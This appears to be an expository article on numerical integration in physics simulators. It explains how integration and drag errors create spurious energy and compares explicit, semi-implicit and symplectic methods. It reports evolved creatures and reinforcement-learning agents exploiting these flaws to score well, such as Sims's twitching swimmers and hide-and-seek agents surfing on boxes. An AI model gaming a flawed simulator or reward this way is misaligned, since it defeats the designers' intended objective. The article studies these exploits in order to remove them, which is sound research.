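# Free energy from simulation error: how agents extract it, and which exploits energy-conserving integration removes

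## How a simulated body can gain energy that no motor supplied

A physics simulator is a program that computes how bodies move by calculating the forces on each one and advancing the scene through thousands of short time steps. Roboticists use simulators to train controllers before risking real hardware, and artificial life researchers use them to evolve virtual creatures.

Real motion is continuous, but a simulator computes it in discrete time steps, each of which introduces a small error. Most of these errors only shift a body's trajectory slightly, but some add energy, leaving the body moving faster or sitting higher than the forces on it could have made it. When an algorithm selects creatures or controllers for speed, they can come to depend on this extra energy. The best-known case is a group of swimmers, evolved by the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims in the 1990s, that twitched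 small body parts to drive themselves through simulated water.

Mathematicians have rules for advancing time that conserve energy very well or even exactly, and using one is the obvious remedy. Whether it removes a given exploit depends on where the false energy comes from.

### One step of a simulator

The state of a simulated system consists of the positions and velocities of all its parts, which determine its future motion. Gravity, springs, motors, drag and contact exert forces on those parts, and force divided by mass gives acceleration. The time step, h, is the amount of simulated time that passes in one update. The integrator is the rule that computes the next positions and velocities from the current ones and the forces.

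A program that controls a simulated robot sets the motor commands, advances the world by one step, and repeats. The *Numerical Methods Primer* for DART, an open-source robot simulator, describes this loop. DART's default step updates the velocities, corrects them for joints and contacts, and then updates the positions.

The simplest useful example is a mass m on a frictionless track, tied to a wall by a spring of stiffness k. The mass has displacement x from its rest position and velocity v. The spring exerts a force of −kx, so the acceleration is −(k/m)x. Three common integrators advance this system from step n to step n+1 as follows.

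| Integrator | New velocity | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − h(k/m)xₙ | xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h vₙ |
| Semi-implicit Euler | vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − h(k/m)xₙ | xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h vₙ₊₁ |
| Implicit Euler | vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − h(k/m)xₙ₊₁ | xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h vₙ₊₁ |

The three Euler methods differ only in whether they use old or new values on the right-hand side of the update equations. Explicit Euler uses only old values. Semi-implicit Euler updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to update the position. Implicit Euler uses only new values, so the unknowns appear on both sides and the program has to solve for them. This takes a line of algebra for a spring, but for a robot it requires solving a nonlinear system of equations at every step.

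A small change in the update formulas can make a simulation gain energy. Suppose a 1 kg mass on a spring of stiffness 1 N/m is released from rest at x = 1 m and simulated with a step of 0.1 s. The spring initially stores 0.5 joules, and the true total energy stays at that value. After one step of explicit Euler, the mass has a velocity of −0.1 m/s but has not moved, because the position update used the old velocity of zero. The spring therefore still stores 0.5 joules, and the mass's 0.005 joules of kinetic energy bring the total to 0.505 joules.

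After a hundred steps, or ten simulated seconds, explicit Euler has raised the total energy to about 1.35 joules and implicit Euler has lowered it to about 0.18. Semi-implicit Euler also gives the wrong total at almost every step, but the total varies only between roughly 0.476 and 0.526 joules, however long the run lasts.

*Examples and Numerical Experiments*, a textbook chapter on numerical integration, shows the same pattern in a pendulum. When velocity is plotted against position, the explicit solution spirals outwards, the implicit solution spirals inwards, and the semi-implicit solution shows the right kind of motion. The chapter calls semi-implicit Euler "symplectic Euler", after a geometric structure of frictionless motion that the step preserves. MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robot learning, omits explicit Euler because its developers consider the semi-implicit form strictly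 better.

Two more integrators recur in this subject. A fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, or RK4, evaluates the rate of change four times within a step. In the form Boedecker and Diehl give in *Systems and Simulation*, it averages the four values with weights 1, 2, 2 and 1 and holds the control input fixed. The Störmer-Verlet method advances the velocity by half a step, uses that velocity to move the position a full step, and then uses the force at the new position to finish updating the velocity.

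Some simulator faults come from the model rather than the integrator. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov separate numerical integration errors from model errors, and note that integrators become exact as the step size h shrinks to zero. A model error, such as a wrong mass, remains at any step size. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) describe faults such as mistyped constants, terms missing from hand-derived equations, and integrators that a programmer swapped for speed. Of these, only swapping the integrator changes how the program advances time.

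### The energy balance of a powered body

Any change in the total energy of the mass on the frictionless spring is an error. That test doesn't work for a robot or an evolved creature, because its motors or muscles are meant to add energy.

Physicists write the total energy of a mechanical system as a function H of its positions and momenta, and call that function the Hamiltonian. It covers energy of motion, height and stretched springs. Over any stretch of time, exact physics requires

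ΔH = W + X − D.

Here ΔH is the change in stored energy. W is the actuator work, the energy that the simulated motors or muscles put into the body, and it is negative when they act as brakes. X stands for other real inputs, such as a gust of wind or a shove from another body, and D for the energy lost to friction and drag. Spurious energy is whatever remains when the two sides disagree:

spurious energy = ΔH − W − X + D.

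In exact physics, the change in a body's energy equals the work done on it minus the energy it loses. Suppose a simulated arm's motors do 10 joules of work, friction removes 3, and nothing else acts on the arm. It should gain 7 joules. If the simulator shows a gain of 9, errors in its time steps have added 2. If it shows a gain of 6, they have removed 1. The arm's stored energy rose in both cases, so a rise alone is not evidence of an exploit.

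A constant energy total doesn't show that the simulated physics is correct either. Suppose a swimmer crosses a tank at steady speed, with the same stored energy at the end of each stroke as at the start. If drag removes 5 joules per stroke and the muscles supply only 4, the integrator has created the missing joule. A plot of the swimmer's energy would still be flat, because the water absorbs the false energy as fast as the integrator creates it. The error shows up only when someone adds up the drag losses and the muscle work separately.

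High speed is an equally poor indicator of spurious energy. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes another of Sims's experiments, in which he rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead of learning to walk, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. Some added a somersault to extend the motion. This defeated the purpose of the experiment, but the energy was real, because an accurately simulated fall only converts the potential energy a tall body starts with into motion. Sims dealt with the problem by letting each creature settle before the measurement began, which changed the test rather than the integrator.

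For motors with friction, then, the quantity to check is the energy balance rather than the total energy. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael likewise replace energy conservation with a power balance in their simulator diagnostic wherever a system has actuators and damping. They add that this balance has its own drift floor, so a small imbalance can appear even in a simulator without a fault.

### Momentum that nothing outside the body supplied

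A faulty simulation step can create momentum as well as energy. When one part of a body pushes on another, the second pushes back equally hard, and the two contributions to the body's total momentum cancel. An astronaut floating in empty space cannot set their centre of mass moving by waving, kicking or twisting, nor can they change their total angular momentum, the rotational counterpart of momentum. Spurious momentum is the change in a body's total linear or angular momentum beyond what outside forces and torques account for.

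Momentum error needs its own definition because a simulator can get energy right and momentum wrong, or the reverse. Suppose a floating robot starts at rest, its motors do 10 joules of work, and the whole robot then drifts away with 10 joules of kinetic energy. Its energy balances, but its momentum has changed with no external force, which is impossible. The reverse happens when explicit Euler simulates two masses joined by a spring in empty space. The spring's equal and opposite forces enter the same update, so total linear momentum stays exactly right while the energy grows. Explicit Euler does not conserve angular momentum, however. For a planet orbiting a star, *Examples and Numerical Experiments* reports that explicit Euler's error in angular momentum grows in proportion to elapsed time and step size, while symplectic Euler has no such error.

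Momentum has a practical advantage over energy as a test because it can be checked while the motors are running. Erez and colleagues removed the ground and gravity from a simulated humanoid, which they then called the "astronaut". Its momentum should stay constant even when its motors run, since motors at the joints are internal to the body. To test whether its energy stayed constant, they also had to disable the motors, the joint limits and contacts between body parts.

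Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues (2022) reused the astronaut to test their physics engine, Dojo. They started it at rest and drove its joints with random commands for one second, at time steps from 0.001 to 0.1 seconds. Any momentum at the end was therefore spurious. In MuJoCo, momentum drifted in every scenario. Dojo, whose integrator is derived from a discretised principle of least action, kept linear and angular momentum constant to machine precision.

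Developers' benchmarks of their own product against a rival's deserve some caution, but MuJoCo's developers had already reported much the same weakness in their own engine. In a comparison by Erez, Tassa and Todorov, who wrote MuJoCo, it conserved linear momentum less well than the engines built for games. They attributed the difference to the coordinates each engine uses. A game engine stores the position of every body directly in space, where the condition that total linear momentum is constant is linear, so integration errors don't tend to accumulate against it. MuJoCo stores joint angles, which make the same condition nonlinear, and a finite step can violate it. Changing the coordinates can therefore improve momentum conservation without changing the integrator.

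All this holds only for a free body. *Mastering Multi-State Dynamics* (2026) tests momentum exchange between a soft block and a rigid box. It explains that the box is loose, rather than a tool in a robot's grip, because the robot's fixed base, joint constraints and actuators exchange impulse with the outside world. Swimmers and walkers do too, by pushing on water or ground, so their momentum can change without any simulation error, and the momentum calculation has to include drag and contact forces.

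Sometimes the outside force that adds energy is itself a design flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of agents trained to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter, because the designers had unintentionally let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. Nothing in that account points to an integration error, and a perfect integrator would have reproduced the surfing.

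### Why search finds the errors

An evolutionary algorithm scores many candidate designs, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. Reinforcement learning adjusts a single controller by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Both select only for the score, so neither rules out impossible motion unless the programmer builds in a check. An integrator's errors vary with the motion, slowing the body in some cases and speeding it up in others, and an engineer who tests a few ordinary movements may not notice a problem. A search that tries many thousands of movements discards those in which the error hurts, keeps the few in which it helps, and varies them further. An error that averages out to zero over random motion can therefore become the main source of propulsion. Lehman and colleagues describe evolution as amplifying minor flaws in simulated physics, and the same effect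 occurs when the physics is learned from data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports on neural networks trained to imitate a robot's physics from recordings that contained no falls. Controllers trained inside some of these networks fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes simulated by the network, but in all 80 episodes run in a physics simulator.

Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably discover and exploit any "energy leaks from non-conservation, or even round-off errors". He considered this an amusing way to debug a simulator, but not necessarily the most practical one.

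*Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* (2026) describes an energy term in the training loss of a learned dynamics model, meant to stop the model from generating "free energy" that a controller could exploit. Such a penalty discourages violations without making them impossible, so a persistent search may still find some. A theorem about an integrator can rule out some violations entirely, but only under its assumptions, which a powered body hitting the ground may not meet. False energy can come from an explicit update, a robot simulator's semi-implicit update, motors that act in discrete steps, or contact. *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026), for example, links repeated ground penetration to a jump in kinetic energy in MuJoCo. The guarantee from a better integrator must be worked out separately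 for each source.

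## Explicit Euler and the swimmers that twitched

Karl Sims created his virtual creatures at Thinking Machines, a maker of parallel supercomputers, and published them in 1994. Each creature was made of rigid rectangular blocks connected by joints, and its body and controller evolved together. The genes for a block set its dimensions, the type of joint connecting it to its neighbour, and the part of the control network inside it. The program could read the same genes several times, so a small genetic change could give a creature a row of flippers.

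The controller took in signals such as joint angles, passed them through small processing units (including sums, thresholds and oscillators), and sent the results to the joints as muscle forces. Sims capped the strength of each muscle in proportion to the largest cross-section of the two blocks it connected.

For the swimming task, Sims turned gravity off and added a drag force on every moving surface. He scored each creature by its speed through the water, and circling scored lower than swimming straight. He also gave extra weight to speed late in the trial, so a creature could not win with a single push at the start. A typical population held 300 creatures. The best fifth survived each generation and the other 240 were replaced, so a run of up to 100 generations could test about 24,000 bodies.

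Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, report that the simulator first used "a simple Euler method", which worked well for typical motion but could accumulate errors in faster motion. Some creatures exploited this by quickly twitching small body parts, gaining energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Lehman and colleagues also describe jumping creatures that exploited a separate fault in the collision code. After Sims patched the faults, creatures evolved other ways to swim, including paddling with flippers and winding through the water like a snake.

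The simulator Sims described in 1994 used a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method rather than Euler's method. This is a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method with an extra evaluation that estimates the error of each step. The simulator used that estimate to adjust the step size, and typically took one to five steps per video frame of 1/30 of a second. The change of integrator may have been the fix for the twitching swimmers, but neither account says so.

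No record survives of a twitching swimmer's energy, the first simulator's time step, the viscosity of its water, the size of the twitching parts, or how often they twitched. "Simple Euler" usually means explicit Euler, but a programmer could also use it for the semi-implicit form. Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, the web page for his video of the project, mentions a reel of "Virtual Creature Bloopers" with outtakes of unexpected cheating. Film of a creature can show how it moved, but not how much work its muscles did.

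### The creatures that hit themselves with paddles

A second story about Sims's creatures has a weaker source, *The Power of Simulation* by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles. She writes that some creatures grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. She attributes this to a bug in how the simulated world defined conservation of momentum.

Hayles gives no reference for the story. Her next sentence quotes Sims's warning about energy leaks, but the warning doesn't mention paddles. In an endnote, she says that Nicholas Gessler, who had Sims's videotape, let her watch it, and she credits him with many of the essay's ideas. The story may have come from the tape or from a conversation with Gessler, but there is no known written source before Hayles.

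It may also be another version of the jumping story, since the jumpers in Lehman and colleagues' account also moved by hitting themselves, knocking two corners of their bodies together. In real physics, such a blow cannot by itself move the centre of mass. A creature in water could gain speed if the blow changed how it pushed on the water, but Hayles's explanation suggests a fault in the collision itself.

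If Sims's code applied unequal forces to the two parts, momentum would have been wrong however small the time step, and a better integrator would have reproduced the error. Or the forces may have been right and the finite time step may have caused the error, since Sims's published simulator calculated motion in joint angles, as MuJoCo does. Hayles's one sentence doesn't give enough detail to tell which of these happened, if either did.

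### How explicit Euler adds energy to a vibration

The twitching swimmers are better documented, and the simplest explanation for them starts with the mass on a spring. Its angular frequency is ω = √(k/m), which is 2π times the number of cycles per second. On a plot of velocity v against ωx, the exact motion traces a circle whose squared radius is proportional to the energy.

Explicit Euler uses only the old values, so it moves the state in a straight line along the tangent to the circle. A tangent always leads outwards. The step has length hω times the radius and lies at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras the new radius is √(1 + h²ω²) times the old one. The algebra gives the same result:

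vₙ₊₁² + ω²xₙ₊₁² = (vₙ − hω²xₙ)² + ω²(xₙ + hvₙ)² = (1 + h²ω²)(vₙ² + ω²xₙ²).

Each step therefore multiplies the energy by exactly 1 + h²ω², wherever the mass is in its cycle. In the earlier example, with a step of 0.1 s, the factor is 1.01.

The growth depends strongly on frequency. With a small time step h, the energy grows over a time T by a factor of roughly e^(hω²T), so ten times the frequency makes the exponent a hundred times as large. At a time step of 0.01 s, a vibration at 0.5 Hz gains about 10 percent in energy in one second, which an observer could easily miss. The energy of a vibration at 5 Hz grows about 12,000-fold in the same time.

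| Time step | Energy of a 0.5 Hz vibration after one second, relative to the start | Energy of a 5 Hz vibration after one second, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 1.10 | about 12,000 |
| 0.001 s | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 0.0001 s | 1.001 | 1.10 |

Shorter steps help, but simulating the 5 Hz vibration as accurately as the 0.5 Hz one requires steps a hundred times shorter, and so a hundred times as much computation.

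Water would remove some of this energy. Suppose a drag force of −cv also acts on the mass, where c is the drag coefficient. If the drag is too weak to stop the vibration within a cycle, explicit Euler multiplies the energy by about 1 − hc/m + h²ω² per step, averaged over the cycle. The vibration grows when hω² exceeds c/m and dies away when hω² is smaller.

This threshold could explain why a simulator would seem sound in ordinary use, such as when an engineer tests slow paddling strokes. With h = 0.01 s and c/m = 2 per second, the threshold is about 2.3 Hz. A 0.5 Hz vibration keeps about 15 percent of its energy after one second, close to the correct 14 percent, but the energy of a 5 Hz vibration grows almost 2,000-fold in the same time.

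### Springs in a creature made of blocks

Parts of Sims's creatures could behave like masses on springs, although the creatures themselves were not masses on springs. In the published system, a spring force pushed back any joint that bent past its limit. Evolution could also produce a controller that connected a joint's angle sensor directly to its muscle, with the sign reversed, so that the muscle pulled harder the further the joint bent. Up to the muscle's maximum strength, that force would have the same form as a spring's.

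Small parts vibrate faster because they are easier to turn. A block's moment of inertia, its resistance to turning, is proportional to its mass times the square of its length. For a fixed shape, this grows as the fifth power of the block's size, so halving every dimension of a small block on a large body makes it 32 times easier to turn. If the joint's stiffness stays the same, ω² rises 32-fold, and so does the rate at which explicit Euler adds energy.

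Sims's rule for muscle strength would have helped, because it tied strength to the largest cross-section of the two connected blocks. On the plainest reading, a tiny flipper on a large body could have a muscle sized for the body. Evolution could also shrink a part easily, since a typical mutation changed a dimension in proportion to its current value.

A vibrating flipper moves a creature forwards only if it pushes on the water harder in one direction than in the other, however much energy it has. It can do this by moving flat side first on one stroke and edge first on the next, for instance. Sims's drag acted only on motion perpendicular to a surface, so such a stroke would produce thrust. Energy from the integrator would make the flipper move faster and push harder than it could with its muscle's energy alone.

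The growth could not have continued forever, because muscles had a maximum strength and a joint could not keep swinging wider without changing the motion. A swimmer needed only a vibration that settled at a high speed, while explicit Euler replaced the energy the water removed. If the first simulator also gave extra weight to speed late in the trial, the scoring rule would have favoured an error that took time to build up.

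### What semi-implicit Euler changes

Semi-implicit Euler removes this growth by moving the position with the new velocity. For the spring without drag, the following quantity then stays exactly constant from step to step:

Q = v² + ω²x² − hω²xv.

Substituting the update rules confirms this, since the old and new values of Q both equal vₙ₊₁² + ω²xₙxₙ₊₁. The first two terms of Q add up to the true energy, up to a constant factor, and the third is a correction that shrinks with the time step.

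As long as hω is below 2, a constant Q keeps the energy within fixed limits, because the correction can never exceed hω/2 times the first two terms. If released from rest, the 5 Hz vibration that grew 12,000-fold under explicit Euler stays between about 86 and 119 percent of its initial energy at the same time step of 0.01 s. The program still calculates the force once per step, so the improvement requires no extra computation.

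When hω exceeds 2, Q can stay constant while x and v both grow, because the correction term can cancel the other two. With h = 0.01 s, that limit corresponds to about 32 Hz. At hω = 2.1, the energy soon grows about 3.5-fold per step.

An evolving body can reach that limit. With a joint of fixed stiffness, shrinking the 5 Hz part to a little under half its size in every dimension raises its frequency to more than 32 Hz. Semi-implicit Euler would have stopped the vibrations from growing over a wide range of frequencies, but evolution could still have produced parts small enough, or joints stiff enough, to exceed the limit. Sims could have prevented this by setting a minimum part size and a maximum joint stiffness that together kept hω below 2.

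The calculation covers a spring whose force depends only on position. The general theorem behind it covers many other frictionless systems, but not systems with drag.

### How water drag can push a part backwards

Drag should only slow a body relative to still water. In a simulator that calculates drag from the old velocity, drag can speed the body up instead. This gives a second explanation for the twitching swimmers, one that doesn't involve a spring.

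In Sims's published model, each exposed surface met a force that opposed the perpendicular part of its velocity, in proportion to that velocity and to the surface's area. For a part of mass m moving in a straight line, the force is −cv, and c grows with the area. An explicit step gives

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − h(c/m)vₙ = (1 − hc/m)vₙ.

Real drag weakens as a part slows and vanishes when it stops, but the simulated force stays at its initial strength for the whole step. If hc/m is greater than 1, the force keeps acting after the part has lost all its momentum, and pushes it backwards. If hc/m is greater than 2, the part ends the step moving backwards faster than it was moving forwards.

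Suppose a part of 0.1 kg moves at 1 m/s, with a drag coefficient c of 25 kg/s and a time step h of 0.01 s, so hc/m is 2.5. After one step its velocity is −1.5 m/s, and after two it is 2.25 m/s. Its kinetic energy has risen from 0.05 joules to about 0.25, even though drag was the only force on it.

The next table compares this explicit rule with exact drag and with implicit drag, which calculates the force from the new velocity. Each entry is the velocity after one step divided by the velocity before it.

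| hc/m | Exact drag | Explicit drag | Implicit drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.08 | −1.50 | 0.29 |

Values of hc/m between 1 and 2 could help a swimmer even though the part loses energy there. At hc/m = 1.5, a paddle moving backwards through the water receives 1.5 times the forward momentum needed to stop it, while exact drag could never supply more than that needed amount. The creature would get more thrust from each stroke, and the drag would also start the paddle on its return stroke.

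The fault persists under a constant muscle force F. The part should settle at a speed of F/c, where drag balances the muscle, but each explicit step multiplies the difference from that speed by the same factor, 1 − hc/m. When hc/m exceeds 2, the part's speed therefore swings further above and below F/c with each step.

### Why small and thin parts overshoot first

A cube of side L and density ρ that moves face first meets drag on its front and back faces, an area of 2L². If μ stands for the drag per unit of area and speed, then c = 2μL², while the mass is ρL³. Dividing gives

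c/m = 2μ/(ρL).

Halving a cube's side doubles hc/m. If a cube one metre across has hc/m = 0.1, a 10 cm cube of the same material has a ratio of 1, and drag stops it in one step. A 5 cm cube has a ratio of 2, and any smaller cube gains speed, an error that can't be seen in the large cube's motion.

A thin plate has the same problem. When it moves flat side first, its area and mass both grow with its width, so the ratio of area to mass depends only on its thickness, and a broad, thin paddle could overshoot as easily as a tiny cube.

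The part also has to be free to move separately from the body. A small block fixed rigidly to a large one adds a little drag to a large mass, so the ratio for the whole stays low. If the block is attached by a joint, it can swing while the rest of the creature hardly moves, and the ratio then depends on the block's own small inertia. An overshooting part would reverse direction at every step, which could look like a twitch on screen.

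With drag proportional to speed, the threshold depends on the part's size but not on its speed. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, rebuilt Sims's system with drag proportional to the square of the speed. With that law, an explicit step would overshoot for a part of any size if it moved fast enough.

### Why a symplectic method leaves the drag fault in place

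Semi-implicit Euler doesn't reduce drag overshoot, because it differs from explicit Euler in how it updates the position, and the overshoot occurs in the velocity update. Without a spring, both methods multiply the velocity by 1 − hc/m at each step. Störmer-Verlet, which is also symplectic, does little better if it calculates drag from the latest velocity in each of its two half steps. It then multiplies the velocity by (1 − hc/(2m))² over the full step, which raises the value of hc/m above which the speed grows from 2 to 4.

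Explicit drag even makes semi-implicit Euler less stable when simulating the spring. The vibration stays bounded while h²ω² is below 4 without drag, but explicit drag lowers that limit to 4 − 2hc/m, which reaches zero when hc/m is 2.

The cure is to calculate drag from the new velocity. The update becomes vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − h(c/m)vₙ₊₁, and solving it for the new velocity gives

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ/(1 + hc/m).

The factor is always between 0 and 1, so drag can neither reverse the part nor speed it up, no matter how small the part or how long the time step. Implicit drag is somewhat too weak. At hc/m = 1, it leaves the part with half its velocity instead of 37 percent. A creature might coast further than it should, but the drag update would not give it energy.

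For a whole creature, the blocks pull on one another through their joints, and the program has to solve for all their velocities together. Let M be the matrix that describes the creature's inertia and C the matrix that describes its drag. With no other forces, and with both matrices held fixed during the step, the update is

(M + hC)vₙ₊₁ = Mvₙ,

where v now lists the velocities of all the joints and of the body as a whole. This is a set of linear equations, because Sims's drag is proportional to velocity. Multiplying both sides by the new velocities shows that kinetic energy cannot rise, provided that C never represents a force that adds energy. The guarantee that held for a single block therefore extends to any number of blocks.

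The position update and the drag update can be chosen independently, and fixing the fault in one leaves the fault in the other. The table shows when an unpowered part gains energy over many steps. The spring column assumes hc/m is below 2 wherever drag is explicit.

| Position update | Drag update | Part on a spring in water | Part with drag alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | Explicit | hω² > c/m | hc/m > 2 |
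| Explicit Euler | Implicit | hω² > c/m | Never |
| Semi-implicit Euler | Explicit | h²ω² > 4 − 2hc/m | hc/m > 2 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | Implicit | h²ω² > 4 + 2hc/m | Never |

Only the last combination deals with both faults at ordinary frequencies, and there drag makes the spring more stable instead of less.

### Which fault the swimmers exploited

The account by Lehman and colleagues fits both explanations. Small parts vibrate faster than large ones on a joint of the same stiffness, and they also have more surface area for their mass. The twitching could be a vibration that explicit Euler amplified, or drag could have reversed a part's velocity at every step.

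Some of the wording supports the vibration explanation. The errors appeared in "faster motion", and explicit Euler's growth depends on frequency, whereas overshoot in Sims's published drag model does not depend on speed. But this is weak evidence, because a part that reverses at every step looks fast whatever started it, and the first simulator may have used a different drag law from the published one. If "simple Euler" meant the semi-implicit form, vibration could explain the errors only near or beyond that method's stability limit, and drag would become the more likely source.

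The move to a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method doesn't show which fault was responsible, because it would have suppressed both. Even RK4 with a fixed step of 0.01 s loses only about 0.13 percent of the 5 Hz vibration's energy in a second. With a fixed step, RK4 would still amplify the velocity of a part under drag once hc/m passed about 2.8, but an adaptive method can shorten the step when its error estimate rises. Neither method is symplectic, so if the new integrator did stop the swimmers, it did so by being more accurate, without any guarantee about energy.

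The anecdote therefore does not establish which fault the swimmers exploited. That judgement, like the drag explanation, is an inference from the equations, and neither Sims nor Lehman and colleagues make it. The distinction matters for the remedy because a symplectic integrator would have removed the first exploit at ordinary frequencies but not the second.

A reconstruction could separate the effects of drag overshoot and amplified vibration. One would evolve twitching swimmers with explicit Euler and explicit drag, then replay the same creatures twice, once with only the drag update changed and once with only the position update changed. Swimmers that slowed to a plausible speed after the drag change would have depended on drag overshoot, and those that slowed after the position change would have depended on amplified vibration. Some might slow only with both changes, since one body could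 use both faults.

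## What a symplectic integrator guarantees

Semi-implicit Euler keeps the energy of a vibrating spring within fixed limits because it conserves the quantity Q exactly. Few other systems have such a simple formula for a conserved quantity, but mathematicians have proved that symplectic integrators nearly conserve an energy-like quantity in a wide class of frictionless systems. An agent can break most of the proof's conditions by pushing, colliding and speeding up.

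### Area in the plane of position and momentum

The state of a mass on a spring is a point on a plane, with position on the horizontal axis and momentum on the vertical axis. A small patch of this plane represents a set of slightly different starting states. Exact frictionless motion moves the patch and may distort it, but never changes its area. For a system with one position and one momentum, an integrator is symplectic if its step also preserves area. A jointed body has one such plane for each position coordinate and its matching momentum. Hairer, Lubich and Wanner (2003) explain in *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method* that a symplectic step then preserves the sum of the patch's projected areas on all the planes, where each area is positive or negative depending on its orientation.

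Explicit Euler does not preserve phase-space area. For the spring, each step multiplies both the energy and the area of every patch by 1 + h²ω². With hω = 0.1, a patch grows to 2.7 times its original area in a hundred steps. Implicit Euler divides the area by 1 + h²ω² at each step.

Semi-implicit Euler preserves area in the position-velocity plane because each step consists of two shears, and a shear doesn't change area. The velocity update changes each state's velocity by an amount that depends only on its position, so it slides the vertical lines of constant position past one another, like cards in a deck. The position update then slides the horizontal lines of constant velocity in the same way. The method preserves area for any force that depends only on position, as long as the mass is constant.

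Area matters for energy because the states with a given energy form a closed loop around the rest position. A step that moved every state on the loop outwards would enlarge the area inside it. An area-preserving step can't do this, so if some states on the loop gain energy, others must lose it.

Preserving area doesn't by itself prevent energy growth from one step to the next, so a proof that the energy stays bounded needs something more. When hω exceeds 2, semi-implicit Euler still preserves area, but it does so by stretching each patch of phase space in one direction while squeezing it in another, and the spring's energy grows.

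### The nearby system that the simulation follows

Mathematicians usually study an integrator's error by comparing the simulated path with the true one. In backward error analysis, they instead look for slightly altered equations of motion that the simulated path solves almost exactly, then study those equations to learn how the simulation behaves.

Hairer's *Important Aspects of Geometric Numerical Integration* works this out for a pendulum with angle q and momentum p, in units where its energy is H = p²/2 − cos q. The true equations are q̇ = p and ṗ = −sin q, where the dot means rate of change. The table gives the altered equations up to the first power of the time step h, and the rate at which the true energy changes along their solutions.

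| Integrator | q̇ | ṗ | Rate of change of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | p + (h/2) sin q | −sin q + (h/2) p cos q | (h/2)(p² cos q + sin² q) |
| Semi-implicit Euler | p − (h/2) sin q | −sin q + (h/2) p cos q | (h/2)(p² cos q − sin² q) |

For small swings, the pendulum's energy changes at a rate of about (h/2)(p² + q²) under explicit Euler and about (h/2)(p² − q²) under semi-implicit Euler. The first rate is never negative, so the energy never falls. The second is positive near the bottom of the swing and negative near the ends, so the gains and losses cancel over a full cycle.

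For larger swings, the semi-implicit rate is still the rate of change of (h/2) p sin q, to this order in h. Subtracting that term from H therefore leaves a quantity that hardly changes. It is the beginning of the modified Hamiltonian, which Hairer gives as

H̃ = p²/2 − cos q − (h/2) p sin q + (h²/12)(p² − cos q) cos q + …

Even with a large step of h = 0.4, Hairer's simulated pendulum agrees closely with the altered equations, whose solutions are closed curves. A pendulum simulated with explicit Euler also agrees with its own altered equations, but their solutions spiral.

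Hairer and colleagues' derivation of the Störmer-Verlet method implies that semi-implicit Euler produces the same positions as that method, but stores each one with the velocity from half a step earlier. This mismatch causes the first correction, because adding kinetic and potential energy then combines the current potential energy with the kinetic energy from half a step earlier. The total is wrong by the change in kinetic energy over that half step, and this error can't build up in a pendulum that swings back and forth.

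Every symplectic integrator has a modified Hamiltonian. An integrator has order p if its single-step error is proportional to hᵖ⁺¹, where h is the step size. For a symplectic integrator of order p, the modified Hamiltonian differs from the true energy by an amount proportional to hᵖ. Semi-implicit Euler has order 1 and Störmer-Verlet has order 2. A non-symplectic method also has altered equations, but they need not conserve anything resembling energy.

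### The width of the energy band for a spring

For the spring, the conserved quantity Q = v² + ω²x² − hω²xv gives exact limits on the energy error. Plot v against ωx, and let r be the distance of the state from the centre and θ its angle from the horizontal axis. Then

Q = r²(1 − (hω/2) sin 2θ).

For unit mass, the true energy is r²/2. Since Q is constant and sin 2θ lies between −1 and 1, the energy stays between Q/(2 + hω) and Q/(2 − hω). The half-width of this range is exactly hω/2 times its midpoint. With hω = 0.1, the energy varies by up to 5 percent on either side of the midpoint, which accounts for the range of 0.476 to 0.526 joules in the first example.

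The simulated states lie on an ellipse tilted at 45 degrees instead of on a circle. As hω increases, the ellipse gets longer and thinner. At the stability limit, hω = 2, it becomes two parallel lines.

The sign of the last term in Q depends on the order of the updates. Roussel (2019), in *Symplectic integration methods*, verifies the invariant line by line for the version that updates the position first, where the term is positive. A program that monitors Q with the wrong sign would report changes even though the integrator conserves Q.

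*A Symplectic Analysis of Alternating Mirror Descent* (Katona, Wang and Wibisono, 2024) calculates the full modified Hamiltonian for energies that are quadratic in position and momentum, and shows that it generally differs from the simpler invariant Q. For a single spring, Q/2 and the modified Hamiltonian differ only by a constant factor of about 1 + h²ω²/6, so both give the same band.

The band limits the energy error but not the timing error. Semi-implicit Euler makes the spring vibrate slightly too fast, at a frequency ω̃ given by sin(hω̃/2) = hω/2. With a step of 0.01 s, a 5 Hz vibration runs at about 5.02 Hz. After 24 seconds it is half a cycle ahead of the true motion.

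### The long-time energy theorem

For the spring, the corrections in the modified Hamiltonian add up to a finite total whenever hω is below 2, but for most systems they don't. Hairer and colleagues give an example in which the terms shrink at first and then grow without limit, however small the time step. Mathematicians therefore cut the series off near its smallest term, after a number of terms proportional to 1/h.

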